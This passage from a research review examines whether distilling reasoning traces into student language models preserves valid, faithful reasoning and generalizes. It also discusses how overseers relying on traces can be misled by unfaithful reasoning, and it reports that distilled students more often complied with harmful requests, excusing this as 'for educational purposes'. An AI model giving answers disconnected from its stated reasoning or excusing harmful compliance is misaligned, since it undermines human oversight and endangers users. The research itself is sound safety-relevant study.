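The model trained with 10% shuffling matched the one trained on clean traces, even though the start of its traces made no sense to a reader. The shuffled block still contains useful numbers. In one trace from the model trained with 30% shuffling, two of the readable steps used correct values from the block, 13 and 22, and the model reached the right answer. In another, the model took 5 from the block where it needed 19, which made its answer wrong. The block seems to store results that the model can use but a person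 can't read. With more shuffling, less of the calculation stays in order, and accuracy on longer problems collapses.

The overall score overstates how useful swapped traces are. The model trained on them always writes out the solution to some other problem and still scored 81.7%, but the model with no trace scored 87.6%. Nearly half of these test problems need four operations or fewer, and both models can solve those without any useful written steps. At exactly 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces solved 19.9%, not far above the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero. Models trained on clean traces generalize far better to longer problems than those trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones, so the content of the steps matters when the calculation is long.

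In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces of a standard search algorithm that a program can check. On one type of maze, a model trained on traces swapped in from other mazes found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for correct traces and 10.0% for no traces. Irrelevant traces helped greatly there, but in iGSM they did slightly worse than none. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer arithmetic problems need more steps in series, each using the previous result, and that a model can't complete them all without writing some down.

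The maze models also wrote valid traces less often on harder problems. Among correct paths, the share with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes as difficult as those used in training to 51.8% on the hardest. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make traces more valid. For a model trained on another type of maze, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%.

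### A real teacher and a real student

These three controlled studies use small models, artificial or highly simplified tasks, and program-written training traces. They also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary distillation in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 DeepSeek-V3.2 solutions to medical exam questions, then used another language model, Kimi-K2.6, to judge each step of the student's traces for factual errors.

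After distillation, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% on a single attempt, and from 74.7% to 84.1% when it took the most common of 64 answers. But the share of steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. On the 784 questions the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so filtering by answer would not have removed the problem. In one case, the student reached the right answer but confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

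An AI judge can be wrong, but two clinicians who labeled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them also found more errors, with increases of about 13 points. The teacher had access to the correct option when it wrote 4.3% of the training traces, and leaving those traces out reduced the increase in errors by about a quarter.

The effect didn't hold for every task and student. The error rate rose less on GSM8K, from 6.7% to 11.3%, and fell slightly on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved in both accuracy and factual correctness on the medical questions. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer carries little information about the facts behind it and the student is capable enough to imitate an expert's explanation without knowing those facts. Their judge assessed each step separately, so the results cover the steps'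 content but not whether the steps follow from one another.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

None of these error rates measures faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing it by changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) similarly altered the internal activations of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, and found that small changes to the activations for the reasoning could flip the final answer. This shows that the answer depends on the reasoning at least some of the time, but it doesn't prove that the written reasoning describes the computation accurately.

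A student's steps can become less valid and still influence its answer. Jiang and colleagues interrupted their student at different points and measured its preference among the answer options. After distillation, the student was less confident in an answer before it started writing the trace (0.64, down from 0.75), and it settled on an answer later. More of its steps were false, but it was evidently not just choosing an answer and then inventing reasons for it. Conversely, in about 8% of one maze model's responses, the trace followed every rule of the search, but the model then gave a different path from the one it had found.

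For people who read traces to oversee a model, a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are sound, especially on problems harder than those in training. Checking a trace for internal consistency isn't enough either, since about half of the invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations had errors that could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. An overseer looking for a model's hidden aims needs faithful traces, and a valid derivation may not be faithful. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating traces as thoughts. Traces can still be useful evidence, though, because even on the longest iGSM problems a right answer usually followed a valid trace.

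### A test on distilled models

To settle whether distillation preserves the teacher's logic, researchers would need a real teacher, a pretrained student and problems whose steps a program can check. Logic puzzles are good candidates. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a symbolic solver to test whether each step in a model's solution is consistent with the puzzle and adds something new. A language model must first translate the steps into formal statements, so people should check a sample of the translations.

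The researchers would train copies of the same student on three sets of equal size: answers alone, teacher traces with right answers, and teacher traces in which the solver has approved every step. They would also test the teacher and the untrained student. For each model and level of difficulty, the main measure would be

$$V = \frac{\text{number of right answers with valid traces}}{\text{number of right answers}}$$

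For the iGSM model at 23 operations, V is 1,626/2,376, or 68%. With 1,000 right answers, a V near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The student trained on answers alone has no trace to check, but its accuracy would show which puzzles need a trace. The other models should be compared on puzzles that all of them solve, because solving more hard puzzles could by itself lower a model's V.

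To also test faithfulness, the researchers would change one deduction partway through a trace and let the student continue. The solver can compute the answer that follows from the altered deduction. A student that relies on its trace should either reach that answer or identify the contradiction and correct it. A student that doesn't rely on its trace would give the original answer without mentioning the contradiction.

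If the student's V stayed close to its teacher's as the puzzles got harder, imitation would have preserved the teacher's logic as well as its answers. If accuracy rose while V fell below that of the untrained student, the student would have learned to choose better answers without learning to justify them. If training on solver-approved traces raised V but not accuracy, students would be able to learn valid steps, but training for right answers would give them little reason to do so.

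## Whether imitation carries over to unfamiliar problems

A student that writes valid steps may still have learned a procedure that works only on problems like those in its training set. Researchers who favor reinforcement learning often argue that imitation has this weakness, and the best-known evidence comes from a card game and a navigation task.

### Changing the rules of a card game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In the first, the model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a queen, an 8, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 under the training rule but 26 under the test rule, so the model has to find another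 way to make 24, such as (12 − 8) × (4 + 2).

In the second task, the model follows written instructions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and took the test with relative ones such as "slightly right". Imitation and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates under the unfamiliar rules, in per cent, counting single moves for navigation:

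| Task | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The starting checkpoint had also learned by imitation, and it already got 80.8% of moves right with unfamiliar directions. Further imitation under a single rule caused the damage. Reinforcement learning also depended on that first stage of imitation. When the researchers skipped it in the text version of the card game, every run failed because the model's answers were too unstructured to earn useful rewards.

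The gains from reinforcement learning also relied on feedback from a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. With ten rounds of checking, the model's score under the new card rule rose by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points with one round. The experiment shows that imitation can tie a model to one rule, but it is weaker evidence about distillation because the model had no long reasoning traces to learn from.

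### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that whether imitation carries over depends on how long the student trains, what traces it trains on and how capable it was beforehand. They trained several base models on 20,480 long mathematical traces from Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics but little in other subjects, and had become worse at following instructions. This matched the earlier reports that imitation doesn't generalize.

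The researchers then trained for eight passes. Scores in programming and science often fell at first but later rose above the base model's. Responses became much longer during the dip and shorter during the recovery. A student tested too early can therefore appear to have only memorized its training problems. Scores also fell under imitation in RLKD's comparison on dissimilar problems, but training there lasted only 100 steps and may have ended during such a dip.

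Repeating a small set of traces helped more than training once on a larger set. With 640 training steps in both cases, eight passes over 2,500 traces gave a score of 59.9 on GPQA-Diamond, and one pass over all 20,000 gave 46.8. Overfitting was a clear problem only with much more aggressive training, when 16 passes at double the learning rate, held constant throughout, lowered scores broadly.

### Learning from an arithmetic game

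Ren and colleagues also varied the training data. One set kept only the final worked solutions from the long traces, and another paired the same problems with human solutions. A third contained long traces for Countdown, the puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B-Base on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond and IFEval (following instructions):

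| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematical traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The Countdown result is the best evidence here that a student can apply a method learned on one kind of problem to another. Countdown traces contain a lot of trial and error and checking but almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet training on them raised the student's AIME score by 27 points. This fits Yu and colleagues' proposal that distillation mainly teaches reusable reasoning behaviors. Training on programming traces also carried over to mathematics, with a student trained on 20,000 of them scoring 60.3 on AIME 2024, not far below the 66.0 from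 mathematical traces.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces, their pattern of searching, backtracking and checking, can drive generalization. But the Countdown traces may instead have prompted Qwen's base models to use long reasoning they had already learned in pre-training. InternLM2.5-20B, a base model from another family, improved only from 53.7 to 54.5 on MATH-500 after training on the same traces. Ren and colleagues attribute this small gain to the model's weaker prior knowledge, which is also plausible. Training another student on shuffled Countdown traces would show how much the order of the steps contributes.

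The poor results for human solutions also have more than one explanation. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, since many skip steps. But human solutions also differ more from the student's own text, and Chandra and colleagues found that this difference mattered even when the solutions were correct.

Small students benefited least. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student improved little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long, like those of the long-winded students in the mimicry study by Hu, Peng and colleagues.

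Training on long mathematical traces also changed the models' behavior outside mathematics. They complied with harmful requests much more often afterward, although none of the training problems involved such requests. They justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes", which appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% before training.

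### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues compared imitation with GRPO using the same 14-billion-parameter base model, problems and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, three of them outside mathematics. The researchers don't claim a general advantage, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward.

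A larger gap appears in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), where Hu, Lu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 920 DeepSeek-R1 traces. "Zero-RL" means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. The training set had one trace for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, and they kept the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They compared their student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. HMMT is another high-school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro covers subjects from physics to law:

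| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 52.3 |
| Distilled student | 920 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 75.1 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6 | 13.8 | 48.7 | 62.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9 | 20.9 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 27.3 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 69.5 |

The student trained only on competition mathematics, but it also scored highest on the science and general tests. Its 4.2-point lead on MMLU-Pro is far too large to come from the choice of questions, since the test has about 12,000 of them. However, part of the student's lead over DAPO reflects answer format. DAPO's training rewarded only whole-number answers, and in one example the DAPO model correctly chose option C but then gave "3" as its final answer.

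Distillation also saves less computation than it appears to. Training the student took at most 16 graphics processors, while reinforcement learning typically needs more than 64 for over two days. But this comparison leaves out the computation used to train the much larger model that produced the 920 traces, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The result shows that copying a strong reasoner can work better than learning without one, as DeepSeek-AI had also found with its 32-billion-parameter student.

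Hu, Lu and colleagues attribute the student's success to flexible reasoning, in which it tries several approaches and checks for its own mistakes. To test whether the student had only learned vocabulary, they blocked words such as "wait", "maybe", "but" and "alternatively" as it wrote. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, and its MATH-500 score from 93.8 to 91.7. GPT-4o still found 4.4 changes of approach per AIME response, down from 7.9. In one example, the student switched to Chinese to express its doubts. These results are better evidence than a word count that the student learned a pattern of checking and changing course, although blocking common words may also have disrupted its reasoning in other ways.

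*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, *Findings of ACL*, July 2026) has the same nine authors and nearly the same abstract. It appears to be a later version of this work, so it shouldn't count as an independent result.

### Teachers that share the student's origin

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (August 2026), Li, Kong and colleagues reported that students absorb a teacher's reasoning patterns rather than its answers to particular problems. Students trained on problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts ended up about as accurate as students trained on problems it always solved. The researchers inferred the transfer from this result and didn't measure any particular pattern, such as the order of steps. They also used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, so their results may not apply to imitation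 of written traces.

Training carried over further when the teacher and student came from the same base model. In these pairs, the teacher was typically the student model after further reinforcement learning. The students approached their teacher's level in programming after training only on mathematics. They also came close to it on Chinese problems and on long problems made by joining several short ones. Teachers of a different origin mostly improved the student on the kind of problem used in training. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student learned less from Light-R1-14B than from the less accurate Polaris-7B, because only Polaris-7B shared the student's origin.

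A likely reason is that the differences between a same-origin teacher and its student are fairly small, so matching the teacher on one subject moves the student toward it on others. The overlap between the two models' likeliest next tokens rose during training for same-origin pairs, but stayed flat or fell for other pairs. The student also takes on the teacher's weaknesses. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score even when the training questions were about science.

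Other studies of on-policy distillation also found limits when the teacher came from another model family. In *CompassOPD* (2026), Qwen3-4B kept improving with a Qwen3 teacher but soon stopped with a Qwen3.5 teacher, and using a much stronger Qwen3.5 teacher made little difference. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a teacher from another family stayed behind one trained by reinforcement learning.

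Transfer through written traces may depend less on the teacher and student sharing an origin. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found that a Qwen3 student took on the strengths and weaknesses of a teacher from another family after training on its explanations. When that teacher had overfitted to its specialty, the student did very well in that specialty and much worse elsewhere. Imitation can also remove a habit of checking as well as add one. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace before training, but in only 12.6% of traces after imitating a teacher that backtracked in 10.6%.

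A student can fail to generalize even when its teacher was made from the same model. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate several teachers, each made by further training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The students nearly matched their teachers on GSM8K and MATH-500 but scored an average of 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B on harder competitions, where the teachers scored even lower. Students taught by Qwen3-32B, which outscored the original Qwen3-8B on most of the tests, still lost 3.0 points on the hard competitions.

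Replacing a tenth of the GSM8K training problems with problems from a more varied collection removed the loss, and the student beat the original model on all five tests. The researchers measured AIME by pass@8 in this comparison and didn't repeat the training runs. Qwen3-8B was already a strong reasoner, so narrow training could lower its scores more than those of the weaker students in Li, Kong and colleagues' experiments.

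### Looking inside the student

A model's internal activations might show whether it has learned to reflect or only to write "wait". Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three of DeepSeek-AI's students with their base models using a crosscoder. This is a network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a vector d_base in the base model and d_student in the student, and the researchers measured how far it belongs to the student by

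$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{student}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_{\text{student}}\rVert}$$

Most features scored about 0.5, meaning both models share them. Those closest to 1, which exist mainly in the student, included features for self-reflection and for checking calculations. When the researchers added one feature's vector to the student's activations, the student reasoned at great length about "What is 5-1?". Removing a set of such features made the student less likely to write words like "Wait" and "Therefore", but hardly affected the base model.

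These experiments show that the features influence what the student writes, but not that it uses them to solve problems. Baek and Tegmark chose which features to remove because they were active on those words, then measured only the same words, not accuracy. They also removed only features that scored above 0.5, so a larger effect on the student was partly built into the test. In the pens example, a feature for "Wait, let me check" could be just as active in the empty trace that keeps only the format. A better test would be to plant the wrong 32 in the trace and remove the feature. If the student then corrected the error less often but subtracted as well as before, it must have been using the feature to check.

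In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small students with LoRA and found a set of directions in the weight changes that students of reasoning teachers had in common. Removing these directions cut the students' use of reflective words to between 0.2% and 10% of its previous level, and the students then wrote short but complete solutions. But removing random directions of similar total size often had nearly the same effect, and no edit raised average accuracy above that of the untrained student. They also cite earlier evidence that inserting a few cue words into ordinary text activates many supposed reasoning features.

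Tracing where a student's steps come from gives more direct evidence that learned behavior carries over. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) sorts the steps in a student's output by whether they originated with the teacher, the student or both. It found that students produce steps like the teacher's on new test problems, but this doesn't show whether those steps helped solve the problems.

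### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether structure needs its own reward, researchers would have to train three copies of one base model, one by imitation, one with step-level supervision and one with a structure reward. All three should use the same teacher traces. A fourth copy, trained with only an accuracy reward, would show how much of any gain comes from reinforcement learning itself.

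GRPO and imitation can use different amounts of computation for the same number of updates. For a model with P parameters, generating a token takes roughly 2P operations and training on one takes roughly 6P. If GRPO generates four attempts per problem, each as long as the teacher's trace, it takes 4 × (2P + 6P) = 32P operations per token of trace length, about five times the 6P for one pass of imitation. The comparison should also include the computation used to write the teacher's traces. Each method also needs enough training to get past an early dip.

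The tests should use newly generated problems with changed rules, as in the card game, because the standard benchmarks may be in the base model's training data and the small ones give noisy scores. Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds.

The last requirement is a control with scrambled structure. For step-level supervision, this means shuffling the labels among the steps before training. For a structure reward, it could mean shuffling the rewards among attempts at the same problem. RLKD's reward gave the four attempts at the pens problem 4, 2, 1.5 and 0 points, and the control would assign these scores to the attempts at random. If students trained this way improved just as much, the gain would not come from structure.

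Existing studies meet only some of these requirements:

| Study and comparison | Requirements met | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: imitation and reinforcement learning | Same starting model, equal computation, new rules | No long teacher traces, no structure reward |
| Ren and colleagues: imitation and GRPO | Same base model and problems, tests in other subjects | Unequal computation, no structure reward |
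| Hu, Lu and colleagues: imitation and reinforcement learning | Same base model, tests in other subjects | Different data and computation |
| EDIT: key-step loss and imitation | Same student, equal amounts of data, unfamiliar tasks | No control with randomly chosen tokens |
| Reasoning Scaffolding: step labels and imitation | Same students and tests | No student trained on scrambled labels |
| RLKD: structure reward and imitation | Same base model and problems, dissimilar tests | No accuracy-only run, no scrambled rewards |
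| SPEAR: structure reward and accuracy reward | Same student, a version that ignores order | No clear sign of repeated runs |

None of these studies compares all three methods. RLKD's experiment on dissimilar problems would be the easiest to extend, because it already trains the same base model both by imitation and with a structure reward.
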